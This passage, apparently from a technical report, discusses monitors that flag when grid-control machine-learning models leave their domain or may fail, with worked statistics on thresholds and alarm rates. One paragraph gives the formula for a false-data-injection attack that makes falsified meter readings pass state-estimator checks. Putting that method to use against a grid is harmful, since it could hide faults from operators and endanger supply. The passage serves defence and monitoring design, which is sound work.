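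They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of which images came from outside the training distribution. Even when the outside images showed entirely new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. A perfect detector can also reject images that the network classifies correctly. Brightening a set of test images cut a network's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

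Something similar happens on grids. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested three neural networks trained on many grids so that they would work on new ones. They compared each new grid with the training grids on five properties, such as the number of nodes and loops, and used a simplified linear calculation (the "DC approximation") as a baseline. On a grid within the training range on all five properties, one network, LUMINA, had 17 times the baseline's error in generator output. Another, GridSFM, kept roughly its usual accuracy on grids slightly outside its range and failed only on the one furthest outside it.

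Error does sometimes increase with distance from the training data. *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) withheld each of ten distribution grids from training in turn, and the grid least like the others had the worst median performance.

Operators also can't tell from an input's unfamiliarity whether an error would be dangerous. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) describes a stability classifier that was right only 67.8 percent of the time on a grid from which it had no labelled examples. It still caught practically every unstable event, because it classified nearly everything as unstable. If the example model failed in the same way, the control room would waste computing time but would be no less safe.

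The better reason to reject unfamiliar inputs is that the company has no evidence of how the model performs on them. To catch familiar inputs on which the model fails, the company needs a monitor that predicts failure.

### Checking the stated limits

The domain monitor runs before the example model in each cycle. It should first check the conditions on data quality (missing values, age of the readings and convergence of the state estimator), because every later check depends on them.

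The age check needs time stamps from the substation. If the control centre stamps readings when they arrive, a reading that spent ten minutes in a queue looks fresh. The check also misses a stuck meter, which sends the same old value with a new time stamp. Real voltages fluctuate slightly all the time, so software can flag a reading that stays identical to the last digit for several minutes.

Next, the monitor turns the breaker positions into a code and looks for that code in the list of 821 permitted topologies. It should require an exact match. Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*, propose a measure of similarity instead. They describe each topology by its singular values σ, a list of numbers that summarises a matrix, and calculate the difference between two topologies as

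√( (1/n) Σᵢ (σ₁ᵢ − σ₂ᵢ)² )

The developers retrain the model if the average difference from the known topologies exceeds a threshold, which they set at 16 for a 68-bus test grid.

This helps decide which topologies to add to the training data, but it is a weak basis for permitting a topology. The threshold came from tests with a single topology that was missing from the training data. Singular values also summarise the whole grid without showing where a change occurred, so two quite different switching arrangements can have similar values.

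A newly built line also has to count as a new topology. Jolotia and Pareek took a model that its developers had fine-tuned on one 118-bus grid, then changed the grid. The model's error near the change rose by a factor of up to 5.5 when they removed lines and up to 20 when they added one. Most developers generate training data by switching lines off, so their data doesn't cover added lines.

The monitor checks ranges and relations last, using simple arithmetic. A load of 9 gigawatts and a wind and solar share of 58 percent are each within range, but together they leave 9 × (1 − 0.58) = 3.78 gigawatts for other sources. The monitor rejects the combination because this is below the required minimum of 4 gigawatts.

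The monitor should also check facts that the model doesn't use. LUMINA's inputs don't include the resistance and reactance of the lines, so when Jolotia and Pareek made 12 lines six times as long, its output stayed the same while the correct answer changed. Its error went from a fifth of the baseline's to 1.8 times the baseline's. An out-of-distribution monitor that read only LUMINA's inputs would also miss the change in the lines. A domain monitor can detect it by comparing the current line data with the line data used to generate the training set.

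### When the monitor and the model read the same bad data

Suppose a crew splits a busbar, but the signal from one breaker fails and the control room still receives "closed". The software then reports the normal topology. The domain monitor accepts it because it is on the domain's list, and the out-of-distribution monitor accepts it because the input resembles familiar data. The model then labels every contingency using the wrong topology. Adding more monitors that read the same signal would not catch the error.

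Evidence that an input is wrong has to come from another source, such as the physics of the grid. If breaker signals show that a line is open, the line should carry no power, so a reading of 300 megawatts on it means that a breaker signal or the meter is wrong. More generally, a state estimator with the wrong topology cannot fit all the flows around the substation. If a meter has a typical error of 10 megawatts and its reading differs from the estimator's value by 80 megawatts, the monitor should reject the cycle even if the estimator converged.

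The outage schedule can also help detect inputs outside the domain. The maintenance planners knew about the split busbar weeks before, so software could have flagged that the reported topology didn't match the plan. The schedule doesn't include unplanned outages, and crews sometimes run late, so a mismatch should prompt a telephone call before anyone trusts either record.

A skilled attacker can defeat the comparison with the estimator. In the earlier notation, zᵢ is a reading and hᵢ(x) is the value it ought to have in state *x*. If the attacker replaces every zᵢ with

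zᵢ + hᵢ(x + c) − hᵢ(x)

then the false state x + c fits the false readings exactly as well as *x* fitted the true ones. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, warns that such attacks can evade the conventional checks in a control system. Readings that travel over a separate communication link make the attack harder, since the attacker then has to falsify those too.

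Shared software can give the monitor wrong values, just as shared instruments can. If the model's input program makes an error converting between kilowatts and megawatts, and the monitor takes its values from that program, both receive the same wrong number. The monitor should therefore read the measurements before that program processes them and do its own conversions.

### Mahalanobis distance and the correlation example

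Range checks miss unusual combinations unless an engineer has written a relation for them. Distance measures look for such combinations automatically.

A model's inputs might include total load and the flow on one corridor, a group of lines that carries power from one region to another. In this example, load in the training data averages 11 gigawatts with a standard deviation of 1, and flow averages 1,200 megawatts with a standard deviation of 200. The two usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. Two operating points both have a load of 12.5 gigawatts, but the flow is 1,500 megawatts at one and 900 at the other. In standard deviations from the average, the points are (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). Each value is unremarkable on its own, so both points pass every range check.

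The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average of the training data and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. For two standardised quantities z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The squared distance is (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5 for the point with the high flow and (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5 for the point with the low flow. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of points have a squared distance below 9.21, so the monitor accepts the high flow and rejects the low one. A value of 22.5 or more would occur about once in 77,000 readings. A power station that rarely runs may be supplying the importing region, or one of the corridor's lines may be out and its breaker signal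 wrong. The monitor cannot distinguish between these causes, but both deserve attention.

The method fails when the data do not form a single cloud around their average. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that it makes strong assumptions about the distribution, whereas nearest-neighbour distance does not. For example, when hydroelectric turbines run at low or high output but not in between, their average output lies in the middle, so the monitor rates a condition that never occurs as the most normal.

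One remedy is to use several averages. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of brain recordings, calculates the distance from an input to the average of each class and takes the smallest. A grid company could use one average per topology. Za'ter and colleagues instead average the Mahalanobis distance to the 50 nearest training points and give the operator the result as a measure of confidence. The design is sensible, but they report no test of whether the model makes more errors at greater distances.

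Another difficulty is inverting S. Many grid quantities almost determine one another, because the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out. The data therefore hardly vary in some directions, and tiny measurement errors in those directions produce large distances. The EEG study adds 0.00001 to each diagonal entry of S to keep the calculation stable. If the variance in some direction is 0.000001, an error of 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance without this correction and about 9 with it. The correction can determine whether the monitor raises an alarm, so the company should record it along with the threshold.

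Finally, a large number of inputs can hide a local problem. With 2,000 independent inputs, the squared distance averages 2,000 and typically varies by about 63. The strange combination of load and flow adds only about 20, which is less than the normal variation. Grid inputs are far from independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it is still a good reason to calculate a separate distance for each region or corridor.

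### Nearest-neighbour distance

A simpler approach asks how far away the closest training points are. *Catalyst* (2026) gives a common form of the score,

s(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where d₁ to d_k are the ordinary distances from *x* to its *k* nearest training points, after the software has put all quantities on a common scale. No assumption about the shape of the data is necessary. In the example, the point with the low flow has few neighbours and gets a high score, and so does a turbine in the middle of its range.

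Repeated records can distort this score. *COMPASS* (2026), a system for tuning supercomputers, uses 20 neighbours by default. On a grid recorded every five minutes, 100 minutes of one unusual afternoon can yield 20 nearly identical records, enough to make every similar point afterwards seem familiar. Merging near-duplicates first, as the kernel method for specifying domains does, prevents this.

The score also becomes less informative as the number of inputs grows, because the distances between points become more alike. For two independent standardised inputs, the squared distance between two random points averages 4, with a standard deviation of about 4. For 2,000 inputs, it averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of 126, or about 3 percent, so the nearest point is hardly nearer than the others. *An Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Electricity Consumption* (2025) cites evidence that nearest-neighbour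 methods lose accuracy on large, seasonal datasets with many variables.

Distance scores are particularly unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar topologies. If the inputs include a 0 or 1 for each line, an outage changes only one input out of thousands and barely changes the score, even though an unfamiliar outage can make a model's errors far larger. The monitor therefore needs the exact list.

### Reconstruction error

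An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Because developers train it on familiar data, it should rebuild unfamiliar data badly. If E is the compressing half and R the rebuilding half, the score is

e(x) = ‖x − R(E(x))‖²

In the correlation example, suppose a simple autoencoder compresses load and flow to one number, their position along the diagonal on which they rise together. It reconstructs (1.5, 1.5) perfectly. It reconstructs (1.5, −1.5) as (0, 0), an error of 4.5, so it detects the unusual combination. But it also reconstructs (4, 4) perfectly, although that is a load of 15 gigawatts, which the training data never contained. A plain range check catches this input, but the autoencoder misses it because an autoencoder can extend a relation it has learned far beyond the training data.

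Averaging the error across inputs can also hide a fault in one of them. If 2,000 inputs have a mean squared error of 0.010 and one meter is then wrong by three standard deviations, the mean rises only to about 0.0145. To address this, *Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification* (Hu and Cheng, 2025) adds the largest single deviation to the error minimised in training.

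One system identifies disturbances in synchrophasor data, which are rapid measurements with precise common time stamps. A conventional classifier correctly identified 98.1 percent of events of types seen in training. When the researchers added one new type, accuracy fell to 81.9 percent because the classifier assigned most of the new events to familiar types. The full system combines reconstruction error, the output of a second network, and a comparison of successive time windows. It recognised 66.7 percent of the new events as new, up from 10.6 percent.

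A company should not treat such a system as an out-of-distribution monitor for the example model. Hu and Cheng subtract each signal's average over a short window, so every signal varies around zero regardless of its level. This makes sudden disturbances easier to see, but it also makes a steady grid at an unfamiliar load look the same as one at a normal load.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these methods produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an input counts as outside the domain. The threshold of 9.21 is valid only for normally distributed data, so it is safer to base the choice on familiar data that the developers set aside.

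The company chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the share of familiar inputs that the monitor will reject. It then scores *n* held-out familiar inputs, sorts the scores from low to high, and uses the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 inputs and a rate of 1 percent, this is the 990th score. At that rate, a model that runs 288 times a day would trigger about three false alarms a day.

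Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, build on conformal anomaly detection, which expresses the same rule as a probability:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The monitor rejects the input if *p* is at most α. If the new input and the held-out inputs are interchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely, the average false-alarm rate cannot exceed α, whatever the distribution of the data. The rate for a particular threshold can still differ somewhat from α. With 999 held-out inputs and an α of 1 percent, it will usually be between 0.5 and 1.7 percent.

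Some software sets the threshold from the reference data itself, as *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does for nearest-neighbour distance. This can work if the software does not count each point as its own neighbour. It does not work for an autoencoder, which reconstructs its own training data unusually well, so the threshold would be too low and false alarms too frequent.

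The guarantee holds only when the inputs are interchangeable, and grid data are not. Successive records resemble each other, and 999 in a row cover only three and a half days and probably one kind of weather. The held-out data should come from many separate, whole days, much as Oelhaf and colleagues used whole simulated events to set thresholds for fault detectors. Even then, false alarms will arrive in clusters. Slow drift also makes the held-out data less representative over time.

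The guarantee also holds only on average over all conditions. If one topology occurs 2 percent of the time and the monitor wrongly rejects half of the inputs from that topology, those rejections alone produce an overall false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The overall rate looks fine, but the model is nearly useless in that topology. The company can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each common topology.

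Most importantly, the method controls the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed detections. A monitor that rejected 1 percent of inputs at random would meet the target. Zhang instead sets the threshold using held-out cases in which the model performs clearly worse than a reference method, and places it low enough to catch a chosen share of them. This controls missed detections, which matter more to the company, but only for the kinds of failure it has already collected.

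### How little testing there is on power systems

Few studies test such detectors on power-system data. Zhang provides the most direct comparison, applying standard detectors to features extracted from a learned controller's observations. The controller sets generators, batteries and other equipment on a simulated low-voltage network with 907 buses. The unfamiliar cases included surges in load, lost solar output, noisy or falsified measurements, and real consumption data from London households. Given one unfamiliar and one familiar case chosen at random, the Mahalanobis detector scores the unfamiliar one higher 96.7 percent of the time, and the nearest-neighbour detector does so 97.6 percent of the time.

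These are good results, but Zhang's second test was less favourable. It used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to check whether higher scores went with a greater loss of performance. The correlations were −0.22 and −0.17 for two detectors that estimate how densely the familiar data cover a region. Both had separated familiar from unfamiliar cases about as well as the nearest-neighbour detector, but their scores did not show which unfamiliar cases reduced performance. A score based on disagreement between several networks, which belongs with the monitors that predict failure, reached 0.61.

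There is also some evidence that thresholds behave as intended. *Learning to Test* (2026) applies a statistical test to simulated generator signals from a 39-bus grid. When nothing had shifted, the test raised false alarms at about the specified rate. But it checks for signs of instability after a disturbance, which is a different task from recognising an unfamiliar operating point beforehand.

None of these experiments took place in a working control room, and none shows how many unstable contingencies a screening model would still miss with such a monitor in place. A checklist that Sanghi and colleagues completed for their load-flow networks includes a test on at least one unseen topology, generation mix or operating regime. That test shows how well a model performs under new conditions, but a company also needs to know whether its monitor would detect them.

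Developers can use simulations to test the monitor. They leave some topologies, seasons and types of bad data out of the material they use to build it, then see which of these it rejects. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends withholding whole families of anomalies in this way, because designers otherwise tune their detectors to the anomalies they know. The developers should then simulate the cases the monitor accepted and count the unstable contingencies that the model labelled "stable".

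## Predicting when the model will fail, and limiting false alarms

A model can also be wrong inside its domain and on familiar inputs. The stability classifier in *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* caught 97.5 percent of the unstable events on a 118-bus grid but only 89.5 percent on a 36-bus grid, although both grids were in its training data. A model-scope monitor, which looks for the model's own errors, is meant to catch such misses.

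### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting values. The models tend to agree when the data support only one answer, but may disagree when several answers fit about equally well. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the ideal as counting how often a model could explain all the training data and still get the new case wrong. An ensemble includes only a handful of the models that could explain the data.

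Suppose the developers of the example model train five versions of it, and for one contingency they predict instability with probabilities of 2, 3, 2, 60 and 4 percent. The average is 14 percent, so the ensemble would label the contingency "stable". A more cautious rule sends a contingency to full simulation whenever any version labels it "unstable". Five models need five times the computing, which is a serious obstacle for very large networks but hardly matters for a screening model that runs in less than a second.

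Models trained on the same data share many of their errors, which weakens this method. If each of the five models missed 1 percent of unstable contingencies independently, all five would miss the same one about once in ten billion cases. But if four-fifths of the misses are common to all five, the careful rule only lowers the miss rate from 1 percent to about 0.8 percent. And if the training simulations all contain the same mistake about how data centres behave during a fault, all five models will probably give the same wrong label.

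Georgiou, Paphitis and colleagues (2026), in *A Mean Variance Estimation Model for Predicting Total Load Shedding*, tried an ensemble on a grid problem. Their five networks predict what share of the load a 39-bus grid would lose in a cascade, a chain of failures in which each lost element can overload others. Network *m* outputs a prediction μₘ and a variance σₘ², which estimates how far off the prediction may be. If μ is the average prediction, the variance of the whole ensemble is

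(1/5) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/5) Σₘ (μₘ − μ)²

The first term is the uncertainty that the networks estimate directly, and the second is their disagreement. The researchers used held-out cases to turn this variance into an interval that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. On the test cases, the interval contained the true value 95.3 percent of the time.

The average error was 4.7 percent of total load, but the intervals widened from an average of 12 percentage points when the grid ran at 60 percent of its peak load to 32 points at peak load. An ensemble without the variance estimates was equally accurate on average, but its intervals were about 31 points wide for every prediction, so users could not tell easy cases from hard ones.

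Georgiou and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical method behind it does not capture gaps in what a model has learned when the grid itself changes over time. Based on earlier research, they expect the ensemble to compensate, but they did not test it on a changed grid.

### Why confidence scores mislead

The cheapest monitor is the model's own confidence score. A classifier usually converts the difference between its scores for "stable" (y₁) and "unstable" (y₂) into a probability that the contingency is stable:

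p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(y₁ − y₂)))

This number is often too high. Even after a network labels all its training cases correctly, training can still improve its score by pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The formula also gives higher confidence farther from the boundary between the labels, regardless of how much data there is at that distance. Suppose y₁ − y₂ rises by 2 for every gigawatt that the load falls below 10. The network is then 98 percent confident at 8 gigawatts and 99.995 percent confident at 5, although its training data contained no loads near 5.

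Developers can use held-out data to calibrate the scores, so that 99 percent of the labels with a score of 99 percent are right. However, calibration doesn't ensure that the model detects unstable cases. About 2 of the 500 contingencies are unstable at a typical moment, so a model that labelled every contingency "stable" with 99.6 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated but miss every unstable case.

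A better test is to sort all the "stable" labels in a test set by confidence and count how many of the wrong ones are in the least confident tenth. If most of them are, the confidence score is a useful guide to which labels to check by simulation. If only about a tenth of them are, choosing labels at random would work as well.

*Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (2025) describes ensembles that identify the plasma's state in a fusion experiment. Their scores were off by only a few percentage points on average, and accuracy rose steadily as the researchers discarded less confident answers. But accuracy dropped significantly near the moments when the plasma changed state. Grid operators should expect a similar drop near the stability boundary, where they most need the right answer.

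Evidential networks try to separate a close decision from a lack of knowledge. Such a network outputs a number αᵢ for each of *K* possible answers, starting from 1 and increasing with the evidence for that answer. Its uncertainty is

u = K / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

With no evidence, every αᵢ is 1 and *u* is 1. With two possible answers and 8 units of evidence in total, *u* is 2/10, or 0.2, even if the evidence is split evenly between them. *u* can also be wrong, because the network has to learn how much evidence to output.

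Acting on this uncertainty can cause many false alarms. *Neural CRC Prediction for 5G NR URLLC* (2026), a telecommunications paper, uses an evidential network to predict whether a radio transmission will fail. Counting every sufficiently uncertain case as a predicted failure reduced missed failures from 3.9 to 0.76 percent but raised false alarms from 8.9 to 42 percent.

### Simulating some of the "stable" labels

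A physical simulation is much stronger evidence than a confidence score. Although the company bought the example model to avoid simulating every contingency, it can still simulate some.

Five processors can run 50 simulations in each five-minute cycle. If the model labels 10 contingencies "unstable", 40 simulations remain for the 490 that it labels "stable". Software that works through the 490 in rotation will simulate each one about once an hour. If it always picks the 40 least confident labels instead, it will probably find some errors sooner, but it may never check a wrong label that the model is confident about. A reasonable compromise is to use 20 simulations for each purpose, which lengthens the rotation to about two hours.

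These simulations cannot reveal an error in data that the model also uses, or a mistake in the simulation software if the developers also used it to produce the training data.

### The 2021 attention-budget competition

Another approach is to predict failures from the state of the grid and warn the operator in advance. The first large public test of this was a 2021 competition with 100 participants. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. The entries were agents, programs that operated a simulated grid by switching lines and substations or changing generator output. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-bus test system, and each of the 24 test scenarios lasted a week in five-minute steps. About once a day, an automated opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours. An agent failed a scenario if any consumers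 lost power.

An agent that had little confidence in its own actions could also send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3, so over a long period an agent could send about three alarms every two days.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, because a later one leaves the operator no time to study the problem and an earlier one is too vague. The best time was 35 minutes before. For an alarm *t* minutes ahead, the printed rule gives a score of

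100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × F

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and 0.67 if it named a wrong one. A failure without a valid alarm cost 200 points, and a week without a failure earned 100. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of operating the grid made up the rest.

The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm in 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up in 4 of 8. In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the closest alarm came only 10 minutes before the failure, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes before.

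The published scores do not quite match the printed formula, but they match exactly if the fraction |35 − t| / 25 is squared. On that reading, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, while guessing among three areas would have got about three right. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that the agents could tell where the trouble would start.

Most alarms also did not precede a failure. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all the simulated days, and gave timely warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been justified, since an agent can be in difficulty and still recover, but an operator who had to investigate each one might disagree.

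Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on 24 other scenarios, all of which ended in failure. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios when the agent did nothing, but in only 10 when a capable agent was operating the grid. The capable agent could often fix the overload, so the rule used its limited alarms on problems that were about to disappear. Adding a simulation of further line losses raised the number of valid warnings to 21 and 13, respectively. An alarm for a capable model therefore has to predict what the model will manage to do, which is harder than recognising that the grid is under stress.

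### Learning from 40,000 failures

In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to recognise approaching failures. They used a 118-bus grid with a hypothetical 2050 electricity mix containing only 3 percent fossil fuels. Three agents each ran 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times. One did nothing, one switched substations when a line reached 95 percent of its capacity, and the third also looked for a better overall topology at 85 percent. The agent that did nothing failed in 99 percent of its runs and the other two in 70 and 69 percent, for a total of 39,635 failures.

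The researchers sorted the failures into five types by comparing the grid just before the failure with its initial state:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures | Agent that did nothing | The two switching agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology (on average, 5.5 substations switched) | 39 percent | 10 percent | 61 and 58 percent |
| Disconnected power lines | 30 percent | 56 percent | 12 percent each |
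| Decreased load | 23 percent | 26 percent | 19 and 22 percent |
| Increased flow on power lines | 7 percent | 7 percent | 7 percent each |
| Increased generator output | 1 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent each |

These types describe what the grid looked like, not necessarily why it failed. The switching agents may have caused some failures by moving the grid into a topology they could not manage. But they also switch more when the grid is in trouble, and longer runs give them more time to switch, so many changed substations could also result from a long, difficult run. A company that uses a switching agent should still remember that the agent's own actions can take the grid out of the domain.

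About a tenth of the failures came from a flaw in the simulated grid. When the opponent disconnected one particular line, other lines overloaded and the grid collapsed in less than 15 minutes. No action available to the agents could prevent this.

Lehna and colleagues then trained five kinds of model to sort moments from these runs into four classes: survival, or failure in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. The best was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It chose the right class 82 percent of the time. With the three failure classes combined, it correctly distinguished failure from survival 87 percent of the time and did equally well on scenarios from a separate validation set.

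The 87 percent figure combines all three warning times, and the longest was the hardest. Twenty-five minutes before a failure, the model's predicted probability of survival still averaged 38 percent.

The accuracy figure also comes from a test set in which half of the moments preceded a failure. In the simulations as a whole, only about 5 moments in 1,000 fell within 25 minutes of one. If the model were wrong 13 percent of the time about both failure and survival, it would correctly flag about 4 of those 1,000 moments and wrongly flag about 129, so only 3 percent of its alarms would be real. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because the researchers took their survival cases from heavily loaded moments, which are harder to tell from a coming failure than lightly loaded ones. However, failures are far rarer on a real transmission grid than in these simulations, which would lower the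 share of real alarms.

The study also shows less about errors made by AI than its size suggests. The agent that did nothing accounts for 42 percent of the failures. Of the 30 inputs that contributed most to the predictions, 16 recorded how long some line had been overloaded, which a control room already monitors. The type of agent ranked only 17th. The researchers did not compare their model with a plain overload alarm, so it is unclear how much the learned model adds.

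A more recent predictor takes the planned action into account. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) describes a network that predicts, for each candidate action, how the grid would develop over the next five steps. The software carries out the action with the lowest predicted risk, observes the real result and predicts again. This substantially reduced failures compared with doing nothing, which is an easy baseline to beat.

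### Alarm functions in AI4REALNET and AINETUS

This work continued in AI4REALNET, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027. As part of the project, Hassouna released the code and trained models from the study of 40,000 failures in *failure_prediction*. A project paper, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), discusses the GridOptions tool and concludes that such tools still need ways to quantify uncertainty and reliability. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, reports that by September 2025 the project had improved its failure prediction with graph neural networks, which follow the grid's connections, and had worked on evidential networks.

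The most developed alarm function in the open-source successor is AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*. It looks one hour ahead and asks whether a switching agent could cope if a particular important line were lost. It works in these steps:

1. One model forecasts every load and generator an hour ahead, and a second estimates how uncertain the forecasts are.
2. An evidential network that imitates the agent estimates how unfamiliar the present situation is.
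3. A load-flow calculation gives the expected state of the grid in an hour.
4. For training, the software disconnects each important line in simulation and records whether the grid fails. A classifier learns to predict this from the grid data and the two kinds of uncertainty.
5. Two language models turn the results into short rules, one writing them and the other criticising them.

A typical rule predicts failure if a line carries at least 74 percent of its capacity while the uncertainty about the agent is at least 0.79. When a rule predicts failure in a live test, the software simulates the loss of the line and prints an alert only if the simulation also ends in failure. In a sample run, it gave alerts 60 and 40 minutes before the agent failed.

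The language models finish their work before operation starts, so engineers can inspect and test the fixed rules. This weakens the cyber agencies' objection to language models in safety decisions. The step-two estimate is more doubtful because it measures the uncertainty of a network that imitates the agent, which may be higher or lower than the agent's own.

The explanations for operators also need checking. An ordinary program translates each rule into an English sentence. In one documented example, the rule requires an uncertainty of *at least* 0.79, but the sentence gives it as *at most* 0.79. This may be an error only in the documentation, but an operator who relied on such a sentence would expect failures in the wrong situations.

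AINETUS's alarm functions are still at an early stage. Bessa's February 2026 presentation, *AINETUS*, lists failure prediction, uncertainty modelling and an explainability dashboard. It schedules the integration of the project's components on a computer at RTE, the French transmission operator, for April 2026. The last planned release is due in March 2027. LF Energy's *AINETUS* still lists "smart alarm management" and dynamic security assessment, the example model's task, as future uses. The forecaster's documentation gives no rate of missed failures or false alarms, so a utility would have to measure both on its own grid.

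### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a monitor checks all 288 daily runs of the example model, and 1 percent of the runs are outside the domain. The monitor detects 90 percent of those and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the others. On an average day, it raises 2.88 × 0.9 = 2.6 real alarms and 285.12 × 0.02 = 5.7 false ones. Only 31 percent of these 8.3 alarms are real, and the total is more than five times what the competition's attention budget would allow.

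In general, if *b* is the share of runs outside the domain, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The result depends heavily on *b*. If the company widens its domain with good evidence, so that only 0.1 percent of runs fall outside it, only 4 percent of the same monitor's alarms are real. In a stormy week when 20 percent of runs fall outside, 92 percent of alarms are real, so an alarm deserves much more trust then than in a quiet period.

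Under the original assumptions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.1 percent for nine in ten alarms to be real. Raising the threshold can achieve this, but it usually lowers the detection rate. When Oelhaf and colleagues held a conventional current-based fault detector to a strict limit on false trips, it missed 38.3 percent of the time windows with a developed fault.

The company can instead require two alarms in a row, or agreement between two monitors. The table compares these rules for an average day. The second monitor has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first.

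| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Outside runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, one run | 2.6 | 5.7 | 31 percent | 0.3 |
| Two runs in a row, errors independent | 2.3 | 0.1 | 95 percent | 0.5 |
| Two runs in a row, errors tend to repeat | 2.5 | 2.9 | 46 percent | 0.4 |
| Two independent monitors, both must agree | 2.3 | 0.1 | 95 percent | 0.5 |
| Two independent monitors, either is enough | 2.9 | 11.3 | 20 percent | 0.03 |

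The excellent result in the second row is unrealistic because whatever caused a false alarm at 14:00 is often still there at 14:05. If half of all false alarms and 95 percent of detections repeat in the next run, as in the third row, more than half of the alarms are still false.

Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response by at least five minutes, during which the control room accepts labels it should not. The rows for two consecutive runs are based on the grid staying outside the domain for hours at a time. If it is outside for only one run, the rule cannot detect it. If it is outside for three runs, requiring two consecutive alarms lowers the chance of detection from 99.9 percent to 89 percent, even with independent errors.

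Using two monitors avoids this delay, but the table applies only if their errors are independent. A comparison with the outage schedule is therefore a better second monitor than another statistical score calculated from the same inputs.

The right balance also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends that operators treat highly uncertain predictions cautiously and trigger a safety barrier when in doubt. This makes sense in a plant, where an unnecessary shutdown is usually safe. Grid operators can't disconnect a city whenever a monitor's result is uncertain, but they can run more simulations.

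For the example model, many false alarms are tolerable if each one only sends a contingency to full simulation. Suppose a monitor judges each of the 500 labels separately, with the same false-alarm rate of 2 percent. It would raise about 10 false alarms in every run, or 2,880 a day. No operator could handle that many, but the 10 extra simulations per run would occupy a single processor.

The number of simulations per cycle is fixed, so the company may prefer to set the threshold by a quota. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) sets a target number of suspicious apps to refer, for example 400 a month, and resets the threshold every month using scores from the previous six. A quota keeps the workload predictable in ordinary months. But a threshold based on past months will refer far more cases than planned when conditions suddenly worsen,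 and a strict cap would leave some of them unchecked just when more of the labels are wrong. A grid company that uses a quota therefore needs spare processors for storms, or a rule for withdrawing the model when the queue overflows.

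## Choosing the fallback and switching to it

When a company withdraws a model, someone or something still has to do the model's work, such as assessing 500 contingencies, regulating a voltage or adjusting a valve. The fallback is what the whole system does while it is not allowed to use the model's output. The company has to choose and test the fallback before the model goes into service.

### What a safe state means on a grid

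A self-driving car that leaves its domain can stop at the roadside, where it needs no further control, but a grid cannot stop. Generation has to match demand every second, and disconnecting a city as a precaution would cause the harm operators are trying to prevent. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) points out that accident theory treats power grids as a prime example of tight coupling, in which one event follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene.

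A safe state for a grid is therefore a way of running it in which the grid stays within its operating limits, would survive the loss of any one element, and does not depend on the model. The staff must also be able to keep it that way for as long as necessary. If a battery supplying 50 megawatts in place of a learned controller will be empty in half an hour, the grid is not in a safe state, although the battery may give the staff time to reach one.

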